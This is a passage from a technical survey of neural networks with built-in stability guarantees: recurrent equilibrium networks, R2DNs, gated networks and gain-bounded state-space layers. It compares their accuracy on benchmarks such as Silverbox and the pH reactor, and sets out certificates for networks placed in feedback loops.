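$$w = \sigma(C_1 x + D_{11} w + D_{12} u + b_v)$$

Here $w$ holds the outputs of the nonlinear units, and $\sigma$ is a function such as tanh or ReLU whose slope lies between 0 and 1. The vector $w$ appears on both sides of the equation, so the units can depend on each other's outputs within a single time step. The units form an ordinary hidden layer if $D_{11} = 0$ and a deep feedforward network if $D_{11}$ has suitable blocks below its diagonal.

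**The contraction inequality.** A REN contracts if there are a positive definite matrix $P$ and a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with positive entries such that

$$\begin{pmatrix} P & -C_1^\top \Lambda \\ -\Lambda C_1 & 2\Lambda - \Lambda D_{11} - D_{11}^\top\Lambda \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} A^\top \\ B_1^\top \end{pmatrix} P \begin{pmatrix} A & B_1 \end{pmatrix} \succ 0$$

To see why, take two runs under the same input and write $\Delta$ for their differences. Let $\Delta v = C_1\Delta x + D_{11}\Delta w$ be the difference in what enters the units. Because the slope of $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, each unit satisfies $\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \ge 0$. Multiplying the inequality from both sides by the vector $(\Delta x, \Delta w)$ gives

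$$\Delta x^\top P \Delta x - (\Delta x^+)^\top P\, \Delta x^+ \;>\; 2\,\Delta w^\top \Lambda(\Delta v - \Delta w) \;\ge\; 0$$

so the distance that $P$ defines shrinks at every step.

**From free numbers to weights.** The inequality multiplies unknowns with each other, for example $P$ with $A$. Revay and colleagues remove these products by multiplying the state equation by an invertible matrix $E$ and the input to the units by $\Lambda$. In the new variables $\tilde A = EA$, $\tilde B = EB_1$, $\tilde C = \Lambda C_1$, $\tilde D = \Lambda D_{11}$ and $\tilde P$, it is enough that

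$$H = \begin{pmatrix} E + E^\top - \tilde P & -\tilde C^\top & \tilde A^\top \\ -\tilde C & 2\Lambda - \tilde D - \tilde D^\top & \tilde B^\top \\ \tilde A & \tilde B & \tilde P \end{pmatrix} \succ 0$$

This is an LMI, but the program never has to solve it. It builds a positive definite $H$ first and works backwards:

1. Take any square matrix $X$ and compute $H = X^\top X + \epsilon I$ with a small $\epsilon > 0$. This is positive definite because $z^\top X^\top X z = \|Xz\|^2$ is never negative.
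2. Read $\tilde A$, $\tilde B$, $\tilde C$ and $\tilde P$ directly from the blocks of $H$.
3. Set $E = \frac12(H_{11} + \tilde P + Y - Y^\top)$ with a free matrix $Y$, which cancels in $E + E^\top$.
4. Choose the diagonal of $\Lambda$ as exponentials of free numbers, and set $\tilde D = \Lambda - \frac12(H_{22} + Z - Z^\top)$ with another free matrix $Z$.
5. Recover the weights: $A = E^{-1}\tilde A$, $B_1 = E^{-1}\tilde B$, $C_1 = \Lambda^{-1}\tilde C$ and $D_{11} = \Lambda^{-1}\tilde D$.

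The remaining weights and all biases are free, since they do not affect contraction.

With one state and no nonlinear units, $H$ is a 2 × 2 matrix and the steps reduce to

$$A = \frac{2H_{21}}{H_{11}+H_{22}}$$

If the columns of $X$ are $(3, 2)$ and $(1, 4)$, then $A = 22/30 \approx 0.73$, ignoring $\epsilon$. $A$ is less than 1 for every $X$ because $H$ is positive definite, which makes $|H_{21}|$ smaller than $\sqrt{H_{11}H_{22}}$, and this is at most the average of $H_{11}$ and $H_{22}$. $A$ is close to 1 only when the two columns are almost equal, and the slope of the formula goes to zero there, as it does for $\exp(-\exp(v))$.

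The change of variables excludes no REN that satisfies the contraction inequality, because setting $E = \tilde P = P$ reduces the LMI to that inequality. The inequality is sufficient but not necessary for contraction, since it uses one fixed $P$ for all states.

At every time step, the program has to solve an implicit equation for $w$. For a single unit, this is $w = \tanh(d\,w + c)$. With $d = 1.2$ and $c = 0$ there are three solutions, 0 and ±0.66, so the model would be ambiguous. The LMI rules this out by requiring $2\Lambda - \tilde D - \tilde D^\top \succ 0$, which for one unit means $d < 1$. A value such as $d = -5$ is allowed and gives exactly one solution, but repeatedly substituting $w$ into the right-hand side may not find it, because the iterates can oscillate around it. Revay and colleagues use a more reliable iterative method, the Peaceman–Rachford algorithm, and solve another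 linear system to obtain the gradients.

They also describe an acyclic REN, in which $D_{11}$ has nonzero entries only below the diagonal. Each unit then depends only on the units before it, so the program can compute them in order without an iterative solver.

**Results on an aircraft benchmark.** Revay and colleagues trained RENs to predict vibrations of an F-16 fighter jet on the ground. They used four experiments of 73,728 samples each for training and three more for testing. The models had about 118,000 parameters, 90,000 of them in the matrix $X$. The acyclic REN had a test error of 16.2% of the signal's size and the full REN 16.8%, so the implicit equation did not visibly help here. An earlier stable network, without the connections in $D_{11}$, had an error of 24%.

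A related formula also limits how strongly the output reacts to input changes. With this limit, called the Lipschitz bound, set to 40, the acyclic REN's error rose to 20.1%, and with a bound of 10 it rose to 30.0%. In the model with the bound of 10, a search for the most damaging input changes found a sensitivity of 8.8, so the certified bound was close to the true value.

### Replacing the implicit equation

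Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, set $D_{11} = 0$ and replace the simple function $\sigma$ with a whole feedforward network $\phi$:

$$x^+ = Ax + B_1 w + B_2 u + b_x, \qquad w = \phi(C_1 x + D_{12}u + b_v)$$

The network $\phi$ must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which existing free parametrisations guarantee for several kinds of feedforward network. The linear part must multiply differences by a factor below 1 on the way from $w$ back to the input of $\phi$. A difference then shrinks each time it goes around the loop, and Barbara and colleagues prove that the whole model contracts.

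The construction adds two terms to the matrix $H$ of a linear model:

$$H = X^\top X + \epsilon I + \begin{pmatrix} C_1^\top C_1 & 0 \\ 0 & \tilde B\tilde B^\top \end{pmatrix}$$

and then computes $E$, $A$ and $B_1$ as before. With one state and one unit, the linear part amplifies differences by at most $|C_1B_1|/(1-|A|)$. Larger values of $C_1$ and $\tilde B$ also increase $E$, which shrinks both $A$ and $B_1$ by enough to keep this ratio below 1.

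Barbara and colleagues compared R2DNs with acyclic RENs of similar size on a graphics processor.

| Task | REN, time per prediction | R2DN, time per prediction | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 vibration | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22 times |
| State observer | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30 times |
| Handwritten digits, read pixel by pixel | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27 times |
| Colour photographs, read pixel by pixel | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 15 times |

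Training was up to about ten times faster. The speedup was smaller for the observer, which trains on single steps instead of long simulations. Accuracy was similar on most tasks, slightly worse for the vibration data and the photographs, and better for the observer.

Much of the speed-up depends on the hardware. An acyclic REN computes its units one after another, while a graphics processor is fast only when it can do many calculations at once. The speed-up could be much smaller on an ordinary processor.

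An R2DN is also easier to enlarge. For the same number of parameters, a $\phi$ with $L$ layers can have about $\sqrt{L}$ times as many units as a REN's implicit layer. To test this, Barbara and colleagues fitted both models to a wavy function of two variables and found that computing time grew much faster for the REN as the fit improved.

### Gates that do not depend on the state

Chaos-free networks, which De Carli and colleagues proved to be ISS for every choice of weights, get their stability from the structure of the gates:

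$$h^+ = f\circ\tanh(h) + i\circ\tanh(W_c u + b_c)$$

The forget gate $f$ and the input gate $i$ are sigmoids of the input and the old state. Unlike in a GRU, the candidate does not contain the old state, so the old state can only pass through $f$. With inputs between −1 and 1, the state stays between −2 and 2, so $f$ has an upper bound $s_f$ below 1. Each step keeps at most a fraction $s_f$ of the old state and adds a bounded amount, which gives input-to-state stability (ISS).

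For δISS, De Carli and colleagues need a condition on the weights:

$$s_f + \tfrac14\|R_f\| + \tfrac14\|R_i\|\,p < 1$$

where $R_f$ and $R_i$ carry the old state into the two gates and $p$ is an upper bound on the candidate. A network that violates this condition can have two resting states. Take one unit without input, with a forget gate fixed at 0.5, a candidate of 0.9 and an input gate of $\sigma(10h - 5)$. A run that starts at 0 settles near 0.01, where the input gate is almost closed. A run that starts at 1 settles near 1.3, because its own high value keeps the gate open.

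De Carli and colleagues remove the problem by deleting $R_f$ and $R_i$. The left-hand side is then just $s_f$, so the resulting decoupled-gate network is δISS for every choice of weights. On the acid-neutralisation data it reached a fit of 95.6%, against 96.1% for the chaos-free network. On the four tanks, with added measurement noise and 45 different splits of the data, its average fit was 92.6%, against 94.0% for the chaos-free network.

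Every decoupled-gate network forgets its initial state, but the design doesn't guarantee a minimum speed. If the largest row sum in the bound on the forget gate is 6.9, the certified factor is 0.999. An engineer who needs fast recovery still has to limit the forget gate's weights.

### Assembling stable parts

When layers are stacked, a deeper layer's gates respond to the states of the layers below. This restores some of the flexibility lost by decoupling the gates, without endangering stability. Once the first layer's states in two runs have converged to each other, the second layer receives the same input in both runs, so its states converge too, and so on up the stack. De Carli and colleagues prove this for any number of layers. The connections between layers can be arbitrarily strong. The matrix $A$ is such a stack, with two linear units connected by the entry 10.

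Stable parts can form an unstable network when they feed back into each other. Suppose two tanh cells each have weight 0.9, which makes them stable on their own, and each also receives $k$ times the other's state. With $k = 0.2$, two equal states follow $h^+ = \tanh(1.1\,h)$, which has two nonzero resting states. If one connection has weight $k$ and the other $-k$, the norm of the combined matrix is $\sqrt{0.81 + k^2}$, so the pair contracts whenever $|k| \le 0.43$. Setting $k = 0.43\tanh(v)$ therefore gives a free parametrisation of this pair. Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine assemble stable networks recursively into larger ones, and Barbara and colleagues count this approach among the few scalable parametrisations of stable nonlinear recurrent networks.

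Connected networks can also share a limit on how much they amplify signals. Massai and colleagues model three connected water tanks with one recurrent network per tank. Training adjusts how much each network may amplify its input so that the whole model satisfies a stability condition. Such a model can have the same layout as the real plant.

### Linear state-space layers

A state-space layer updates its state $h$ linearly, $h^+ = Ah + Bd$, where $d$ is the layer's input. A nonlinear function acts on the layer's output, outside the recurrence. The linear part is stable exactly when all eigenvalues of $A$ have magnitude below 1, so no worst-case bound is necessary.

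One can choose $A$ to be diagonal, with complex entries

$$\lambda_j = \exp\big(-\exp(\mu_j) + i\exp(\theta_j)\big)$$

This is the scalar formula with a rotation added. $\mu_j$ sets how fast a component of the state decays, and $\theta_j$ sets how fast it oscillates. With $\mu_j = -3$ and $\theta_j = 0$, the component loses about 5% of its size per step and completes a cycle every 6.3 steps. Requiring a diagonal matrix barely restricts the linear layer, because nearly every matrix becomes diagonal in suitable complex coordinates.

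The linear recurrence also makes long sequences fast to process. Two steps $h \to a_1h + b_1$ and $h \to a_2h + b_2$ combine into one step of the same form, $h \to a_2a_1h + (a_2b_1 + b_2)$. A parallel scan combines neighbouring pairs of steps simultaneously, then repeats this on the results, so 2,048 steps take 11 rounds. Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* that a REN cannot process a sequence this way.

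A layer whose eigenvalues all lie inside the unit circle can still amplify its input strongly. With $a = 0.999$ and $B = 1$, a constant input of 1 drives the state towards 1,000. Massai and colleagues therefore bound the gain $\gamma$, the largest ratio of output size to input size, where the size of a sequence is the square root of its sum of squares over all time steps. They give two free parametrisations of linear layers whose gain never exceeds a chosen value.

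The first can represent almost every linear layer with such a gain and equal numbers of states, inputs and outputs. Its matrix $A$ has no diagonal structure, so it cannot use a parallel scan. The second keeps $A$ diagonal and scales down the input and output matrices until a fixed diagonal certificate $P$ proves the bound. It cannot represent layers that need a certificate with products between different state components.

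In one experiment, both versions had to imitate a linear system with eight states and a gain of 3. When the limit was somewhat above 3, the complete version recovered the true gain. The diagonal version's gain stayed well below 3, even with a limit of 12, and it fitted the data less well at every limit tested.

Inside a full network, the complete version was again more accurate but slower. On a benchmark with two water tanks, its average test error was 0.32 and training took 83 seconds, compared with 0.43 and 13 seconds for the diagonal version.

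The certified gain of a full network is the product of the bounds for its layers. Each layer adds its input to its output, so a layer whose branch has a gain of 1 has a bound of 2. Three such layers give a bound of 8, and the formula divides the network's output weights by 8 to compensate. The true gain may be much smaller, even if the bound on each linear part is tight.

Starting values matter because long memory is slow to learn. In the complete version, a number $\alpha$ sets the magnitude of all initial eigenvalues to $\sqrt{2\sigma(\alpha)/(3-\sigma(\alpha))}$. With $\alpha = 0$ the magnitude is 0.63, which leaves 1% of a state after ten steps. With $\alpha = 4.6$ it is 0.99, which leaves 93%. Massai and colleagues found that starting near the target's memory length helped both versions, especially the complete one. But they knew that length in advance in this test, and an engineer with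 a new plant usually does not.

Some designs guarantee stability only in continuous time. Zakwan and colleagues note that converting them to discrete time can lose the guarantee. For example, $\dot x = -x$ is stable, but simulating it with the forward Euler method in steps of three time units gives $x^+ = x - 3x = -2x$, which is unstable.

### What these designs leave out

By design, no contracting network can reproduce the tanh cell with weight 1.2, which has two resting states. Contracting networks can still be useful for such plants. Revay and colleagues trained a REN to estimate the state of a simulated chemical reaction in which runs from different starting states do not converge. The REN received one measurement from the middle of the reactor as an input, and its estimate quickly approached the true state. Contraction guarantees that all the REN's estimates converge to each other, but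 their accuracy depends on how well it has learned the reaction.

Other exclusions come from the formula.

| Design | Proved for every choice of the free numbers | What it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| REN | Contraction, with a chosen Lipschitz bound if desired | Contracting models that need more than one fixed $P$ |
| R2DN | Contraction; a chosen Lipschitz bound if $D_{22} = 0$ | Models whose loop does not fit the two separate bounds |
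| Chaos-free network | ISS | Candidates that depend on the old state |
| Decoupled-gate network | δISS | Gates that depend on their own layer's state |
| Gain-bounded layer, complete | Gain at most $\gamma$ | Almost no linear layers of equal dimensions |
| Gain-bounded layer, diagonal | Gain at most $\gamma$ | Layers without a diagonal certificate |

The evidence that networks with built-in stability can still be expressive is strongest for RENs. Revay and colleagues show that RENs include all stable linear systems, deep feedforward networks, and the sets of contracting recurrent networks known at the time. This proves that weights representing these models exist, but not that training will find them. For R2DNs, Barbara and colleagues argue that the two separate bounds exclude fewer networks than they seem to, because training can rescale the signals between the linear part and $\phi$. They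 do not prove that R2DNs can represent every contracting REN.

Another objection to state-space layers is that their recurrence is linear. Barbara and colleagues cite evidence that small networks with nonlinear recurrence can solve some state-tracking and recall tasks that large linear ones cannot. This gives RENs and R2DNs only a limited advantage, since a contracting network also forgets and can track such a state only for a limited time.

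The objection that free parametrisation suits only new architectures is partly right. An engineer cannot convert a trained GRU exactly into a REN, because the GRU's gates multiply two quantities that both depend on the state. The REN would have to be trained from scratch, whereas projection or a penalty can start from the existing weights.

But one can also write a free parametrisation for an old architecture. For the MGU, such a formula can replace the projection onto row-sum limits that guarantee δISS. To keep a row's absolute sum below its limit $c$, compute the row from a free vector $v$ as

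$$\frac{c\,v}{1 + \sum_i |v_i|}$$

Every choice of $v$ then gives a δISS network, and training can use Adam without any correction. But the gate's range is still as narrow as with projection, because the limits are the same.

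## How do the methods compare, and what accuracy does stability cost?

The accuracy lost by requiring stability can range from almost none to most of what a neural network gains over a linear model. In the main published comparison, on a simulated chemical reactor, certified networks predicted almost as well as unconstrained ones unless they were trained with projection. On measurements from an electronic oscillator, the best certified network in the same study had 2.5 to 4.6 times the error of an unconstrained network from the literature.

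### The pH-reactor comparison

De Carli and colleagues compared their training methods for MGUs on a simulated reactor in which a flow of alkali controls the pH while acid disturbs it. They used 15 sequences for training, four for validation and one for testing, each covering about five and a half hours of operation in 2,000 steps. Every network had a single layer of seven units, which gives the MGU 134 weights and the GRU 197. They trained each network for 2,000 epochs and repeated each method 30 times, starting from different random weights.

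| Training method | Network | Median share of epochs that met δISS | Fit on the test sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | MGU, GRU | 0% | Highest median, smallest spread |
| Penalty | GRU | High | Slightly lower |
| Penalty | MGU | 80% | Slightly lower |
| Penalty and warm start | MGU | 85% | Slightly lower |
| Penalty and projection, with or without warm start | MGU | Above 90% | Much lower |

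They plot the fits but give no medians. They quote a fit of 96.5% for an earlier seven-unit LSTM trained with a penalty, and their penalised MGUs and GRUs fit slightly worse. The constrained MGUs' results also depended more on the random starting weights, so an engineer who uses these methods should train several networks and compare their validation errors. The 30 runs show how much the outcome varies with the starting weights, but not how much it would vary with other test data, because there was only one test sequence.

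The five points that the warm start added correspond to 100 epochs. A run without a warm start begins outside the stable region and takes some time to enter it, which alone could account for the difference. The warm start may therefore have done little to keep the network inside the region later.

Projection restricted the networks more than δISS requires. It capped the norm of the candidate's recurrent matrix at 0.99, but the δISS condition allows larger norms when the gate's upper bound is below 0.62 and the gate does not depend on the old state. Projection excludes the networks with the strongest recurrence. De Carli and colleagues also suspect that projection narrows the search too much. In the time plots, the median network trained with both projection and a warm start missed steady pH levels and large disturbances that the other networks followed.

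Projection does better when it can use an exact stability condition. *A Novel Schur Decomposition-Based Weight Projection Method for Stable State-Space Neural-Network Architectures* (2026) tests models whose state matrix must have all its eigenvalues inside the unit circle. A Schur decomposition writes this matrix as a product of length-preserving matrices and a nearly triangular one, from which the eigenvalues can be read directly. One benchmark has 50 random stable systems, each with five states and 300 training samples. Epochs tended to be shorter with a penalty than with projection, but the penalty consistently needed more of them, which the paper attributes to its lack of a strict guarantee. The paper proposes this projection itself, so the test is not neutral, but it does suggest that the poor result on the reactor came from the particular set that De Carli and colleagues projected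 onto.

### Certified epochs and the certified network

The percentages in the table are the shares of training epochs in which the network met the δISS condition, and they are a poor guide to whether the returned network is certified. For example, a run that meets the condition in only 20 of its 2,000 epochs has a share of 1%, but stability-driven early stopping still returns a certified network from one of those 20.

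All four stability-promoting methods used the stability check, and every run returned a δISS network. A share of 90% therefore gives no stronger guarantee than 80% to an engineer who only needs the final model to be certified.

The share of networks that are certified can still affect accuracy. In the median run with a penalty alone, the program could choose among about 1,600 networks and had to reject the other 400, however well they predicted. But the projection runs had the most certified networks to choose from and the worst fits, so the quality of the candidates mattered more than their number.

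The share also says nothing about updates within an epoch, because the program checked the condition only once per epoch.

### The Silverbox test

Silverbox is an electronic circuit that behaves like a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Its standard test data contain a multisine (a sum of many sine waves) and an "arrow", a signal whose amplitude grows until it leaves the range of the training data. Researchers report separate errors for the full arrow and for the part that requires no extrapolation.

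De Carli and colleagues compared MGUs trained with a penalty and a warm start to GRUs trained with a penalty alone. For unconstrained results, they referred to *Baseline Results for Selected Nonlinear System Identification Benchmarks* (Champneys, Beintema and colleagues, 2024), which tested ten standard methods on five benchmarks without tailoring them to each problem. The table combines results from both studies, with errors given as root mean squares in millivolts.

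| Model | Multisine | Full arrow | Arrow without extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with two states | 6.96 | 14.4 | 6.58 |
| Unconstrained plain recurrent network | 1.64 | 4.88 | 1.73 |
| Unconstrained GRU | 1.49 | 2.80 | 0.947 |
| Stable MGU | 5.27 | 6.88 | 4.37 |
| Stable GRU | 24.67 | 24.38 | 19.37 |

De Carli and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal and the stable MGU comparable to the plain recurrent network. They base this on the full arrow test, where the stable MGU's error is 1.4 times the plain network's and 2.5 times the unconstrained GRU's. On the other two tests, its error is 2.5 and 3.2 times the plain network's, and 4.6 and 3.5 times the GRU's.

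The accuracy loss looks smaller on the full arrow because the unconstrained networks' errors grow by a larger factor there than the stable MGU's. *A guided residual search for nonlinear state-space identification* (2026) finds that most of its own model's error on this signal comes from extrapolating beyond the training data, where neural networks are weak. Stability does not remove that weakness, and it also adds error inside the training range.

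The accuracy lost by enforcing stability is too large to call "marginal". The linear model is a useful baseline because its stability can be checked exactly from two eigenvalues. The stable MGU is more accurate than the linear model on all three tests, but it keeps only part of the unconstrained GRU's improvement over that model: 31% on the multisine, 65% on the full arrow and 39% on the arrow without extrapolation. The stable GRU is less accurate than the linear model on all three.

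It is unclear how much of the gap comes from stability, because De Carli and colleagues trained no unconstrained MGU on Silverbox. Some of the gap may be due to shorter training, since the stable networks were trained for 2,000 epochs, while Champneys and colleagues used 10,000 to 20,000 epochs and ten random starts per network.

The comparison between the two stable networks is also uneven. Both have three layers, but the MGU has 64 units per layer and about 42,700 weights, while the GRU has eight units per layer and about 1,300 weights. The sizes differ because De Carli and colleagues tried 48 combinations of depth, width and input history for each type and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Larger GRUs did even worse than the one they kept.

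The penalty may explain why. The GRU condition contains a factor that grows exponentially with the update gate's weights. By a rough calculation, the usual starting weights give one of the deeper layers an initial penalty near 1 if it has eight units and in the thousands if it has 64. By comparison, a network that always outputs zero has a prediction error of at most about 1 on data scaled between −1 and 1. Early training of a wide GRU would therefore mostly shrink the gate weights and do little to fit the data. A warm start would have avoided this, but only the MGU got one. The result shows that one training recipe worked better than another on this circuit, but it is weak evidence that MGUs are better suited to stability than GRUs.

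A third test suggests that they are about equally suited. De Carli and colleagues trained the same two combinations on the four-tank system, this time with three layers of seven units each. They added noise to the output with a variance of 1%, 10% or 20% of the signal's and ran 50 trainings at each level. The stable MGU, which has a third fewer weights, was about as accurate as the stable GRU at every noise level and sometimes more accurate. The test included no unconstrained network, so it does not measure how much accuracy is lost by enforcing stability.

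### Older results on language and music

In the late 2010s, Miller and Hardt measured how much projection reduces performance on four sequence tasks. They tuned an unconstrained network for each task, then trained it again with projection and the same settings. Lower numbers are better except for the F1 score.

| Task and measure | Plain network, unconstrained | Plain network, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
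|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, negative log-likelihood | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in flight queries, F1 score | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words in Wikitext-2, perplexity | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters in Penn Treebank, bits | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Enforcing stability barely reduced the accuracy of plain recurrent networks. The stable LSTM matched the ordinary LSTM on music and nearly matched it on flight queries, but did worse on language. Its perplexity on words was 18% higher, where a perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. On character prediction, it lost the LSTM's entire advantage over the plain network.

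These figures may overstate the accuracy lost by enforcing stability, because the settings suited the unconstrained networks. The shrink-tunnel experiment by De Carli and colleagues was biased toward the stable networks, which predicted better.

Miller and Hardt then tested whether the better LSTMs were really unstable. When they searched on sequences from the data, even the worst pairs of states they found had drawn closer after about 80 characters or 100 words. The networks also gained little from context beyond a certain length, and their gradients vanished as they do in stable models. Miller and Hardt conclude that these LSTMs operate in the stable regime on real data and that the gap in the table is "illusory".

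That conclusion goes too far, because a gap that has closed after 100 words may still be wide after 20, and 20 words of context help a lot in predicting language. The certified LSTM forgets much faster. If its forget gate can't exceed 0.6, for example, the cell directly keeps at most 0.6% of its content after ten words. The unconstrained network also forgets eventually, but it can use a longer stretch of text. Miller and Hardt's test does show that the accuracy loss need not come from stability itself, because a network can forget over 100 words and still predict well. They say that a weaker stability condition might narrow the accuracy gap, but also that stability might take away capacity that some tasks need.

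### The memory that contraction takes away

Contraction limits a network's memory under any training method, because its definition requires the effect of old inputs to decay at a geometric rate. After 50 steps, at most $\lambda^{50}$ of an input's first effect on the state is left. This bound is 0.5% for $\lambda = 0.9$, about 60% for $\lambda = 0.99$, and 95% for $\lambda = 0.999$.

The measure of distance makes some difference. Barbara and colleagues use a definition of contraction that allows an overshoot $K$, so the gap after $t$ steps is at most $K\lambda^t$ times the initial gap. The hand-worked matrix with the entry 10 had an overshoot of 14.1 in ordinary length. With that overshoot and $\lambda = 0.9$, up to 7% of the initial gap can remain after 50 steps, compared with 0.5% without the overshoot. Forgetting can therefore take about 25 steps longer.

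Choosing $\lambda$ close to 1 gives the network a longer memory, but faulty readings then last as long as useful ones. Input-dependent gates reduce this conflict because they can hold the state while nothing happens and clear it when something new arrives. The actual rate of forgetting therefore varies, although the certified factor stays at its worst-case value. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) develops a theory of what long memory requires when a single contraction margin applies everywhere. It notes that selective state-space models, which use the input to determine what to keep, can fall outside this theory, and that a state-dependent margin would change its conclusions.

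Whether the loss of accuracy matters depends on the plant. If a water tank drains within an hour, earlier inflows no longer affect its level, so a model of the tank needs no memory beyond that hour. Requiring stability doesn't exclude any behavior essential to modeling such systems. According to *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2025), RENs can approximate any contracting system with fading memory as closely as desired, though any class of finite size still brings an approximation error.

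Silverbox may be a harder case. Under strong periodic forcing, an oscillator with a stiffening spring can settle into either of two oscillations depending on where it started, which a δISS model cannot reproduce. If the Silverbox circuit does this at the amplitudes in the data, requiring stability causes part of the stable networks' error.

### How much the condition adds to the cost

A conservative condition can shorten the memory far more than contraction requires, and for the MGU one can calculate by how much. Take an MGU whose gate responds only to the input, with upper bound $s$ on the gate and norm $r$ for the candidate's recurrent matrix. Two runs under the same input then have the same gate values, and the gap between them shrinks at each step to at most

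$$s + (1-s)\,s\,r$$

times its size. The MGU condition requires $s + s^2 r < 1$. The largest $r$ that it allows turns the bound into $2s + 1/s - 2$.

For a gate that moves between 0.3 and 0.7, so that $s = 0.7$, this is 0.83. In every such network that passes the condition, a difference shrinks by at least 17% per step, and less than 0.01% of it remains after 50 steps. For a tenth to remain after 50 steps, $s$ has to be below 0.53 or above 0.95. Below 0.53, the gate hardly moves, and above 0.95, $r$ has to be below about 0.05, so the candidate barely depends on the old state.

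The GRU condition, which is also valid for MGUs, is $s + (1-s)\,s\,r < 1$ in this case. It only requires the bound above to be below 1 and sets no further limit on memory. For example, an MGU with one unit, a constant gate of 0.7 and a recurrent weight of 1.41 satisfies it and loses only about 1% of its state per step near zero. The same network fails the MGU condition, whose left-hand side is 1.39. Both conditions guarantee the same property, so the difference in the memory they allow comes entirely from how their proofs bound the gate.

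This supports those who blame the conditions. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) also calls the usual GRU and LSTM conditions conservative. It points to a less conservative method based on integral quadratic constraints, which describe a nonlinearity by inequalities between its inputs and outputs. That method covers only networks without gates, so it does not apply to the gated networks that lost the most accuracy.

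The experiments do not show how much accuracy a milder condition would recover. The most direct test would be to train the same MGU twice, once with each condition, on a task where memory matters. On the reactor, even the stricter condition reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that this task does not need much more memory than the condition allows.

### The methods side by side

In the table, training with a penalty includes checking the condition before saving a network. The accuracy results come from different tasks and networks, so a method that loses less accuracy is not necessarily better.

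| Method | Guarantee during training | Guarantee at the end | Added work | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | None | Best on the reactor and on most language tasks |
| Penalty | None | δISS if any saved network passes | Row sums at every update | Slightly lower on the reactor; stable GRU worse than a linear model on Silverbox |
| Penalty and warm start | Certified at the start only | δISS, in the worst case for the untrained network | A few seconds more | Slightly lower on the reactor; 2.5 to 4.6 times the error of an unconstrained GRU on Silverbox |
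| Penalty and row projection, MGU | ISS | δISS if any saved network passes | Row projection at every update | Much lower on the reactor |
| Clipped singular values, plain network | Contraction | Contraction | One matrix decomposition per update | About equal on music and language |
| Row limits, LSTM | Contraction over several steps | The same | Row scaling at every update | Equal on music; perplexity 18% higher on Wikitext-2 |
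| Barrier, or rejected steps | The chosen condition at every accepted update | The same | One test per attempted step | No comparison for the stability of a recurrent state |
| Decoupled-gate network | δISS | δISS | None | Fit half a point below the chaos-free network on the reactor |
| REN or R2DN | Contraction | Contraction | Computing the weights from free numbers; an REN is also slow to run | REN more accurate than an earlier stable network on aircraft vibrations |

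## What must be proved when the network is part of a feedback loop?

When a network is part of a feedback loop, the proof has to cover the network and the physical system together, because two stable parts can form an unstable whole. The plant $x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t) + u(t)$ loses a tenth of its state per step when it receives no input. The controller $u = 0.2\,x$ has no state of its own, so nothing inside it can run away. Together they give

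$$x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t)$$

which grows without limit. With the opposite sign, $u = -0.2\,x$, the state shrinks by 30% per step.

By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if the product of the plant's gain and the controller's gain is below 1. A constant input of 1 eventually moves this plant by $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and the controller multiplies the state by 0.2, so a signal can double on its way around the loop. Any memoryless network with a gain below 0.1 is safe with this plant, so a network with a built-in gain bound can be useful here. But the test doesn't account for signs, so it cannot certify $u = -0.2\,x$. It also cannot certify a loop with an unstable plant, because the plant's gain is infinite. To do better, an engineer needs a Lyapunov function for the joint state of the loop, which includes the network's state if the network is recurrent.

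### One matrix inequality for the whole loop

Suppose the controller is $u = -0.2\tanh(x)$, and write $\eta = \tanh(x)$. Since $\eta$ always lies between 0 and $x$, the product $\eta(x-\eta)$ is never negative. The square of the next state is

$$(0.9\,x - 0.2\,\eta)^2 = 0.81\,x^2 - 0.36\,\eta(x-\eta) - 0.32\,\eta^2 \le 0.81\,x^2$$

so the state shrinks by at least a tenth per step. The proof uses only the limits on tanh, so it covers every other curve between zero and its input as well.

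*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* extends this calculation to linear plants with many states. The controller there is

$$\eta = \phi(W\eta + Uy), \qquad u = Ky + V\eta$$

where $y$ is the plant's measured output. The units' outputs $\eta$ solve an equation at every time step, as in a recurrent equilibrium network, but the controller carries no state from one step to the next. If every absolute row sum of $W$ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution.

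Let $z_i$ be the input to unit $i$, and let $m_i$ and $M_i$ be the smallest and largest possible ratios of its output to its input. The loop is stable if there are a positive definite matrix $P$, numbers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and a rate $\rho < 1$ such that, for all $x$ and $\eta$,

$$(x^+)^\top P x^+ - \rho^2\, x^\top P x + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,(\eta_i - m_i z_i)(M_i z_i - \eta_i) \le 0$$

Every product in the sum is nonnegative in the real network, so each step multiplies $x^\top P x$ by at most $\rho^2$. For a fixed controller and rate, the condition is an LMI in $P$ and the $\lambda_i$. The example above has $P = 1$, $\lambda = 0.18$ and $\rho = 0.9$.

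A controller with tanh or ReLU units can be impossible to certify when the plant is unstable. For both functions, the certificate assumes only that the ratio of output to input lies between 0 and 1. A function that is zero everywhere also meets this condition, so the certificate would have to cover a controller whose nonlinear units do nothing. If the linear term $Ky$ does not stabilise the plant by itself, no such certificate exists. The paper's certified example, for the unstable plant $x^+ = 1.2\,x + u$, avoids this by using a leaky ReLU, whose ratio stays between 0.5 and 1.

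That example has one plant state and two hidden units with hand-picked weights. Its certificate also bounds a running cost, which combines the squared state and input over all future steps. For an initial state $x_0$, the bound is $1.3006\,x_0^2$, about 21% above the exact cost of $1.0744\,x_0^2$.

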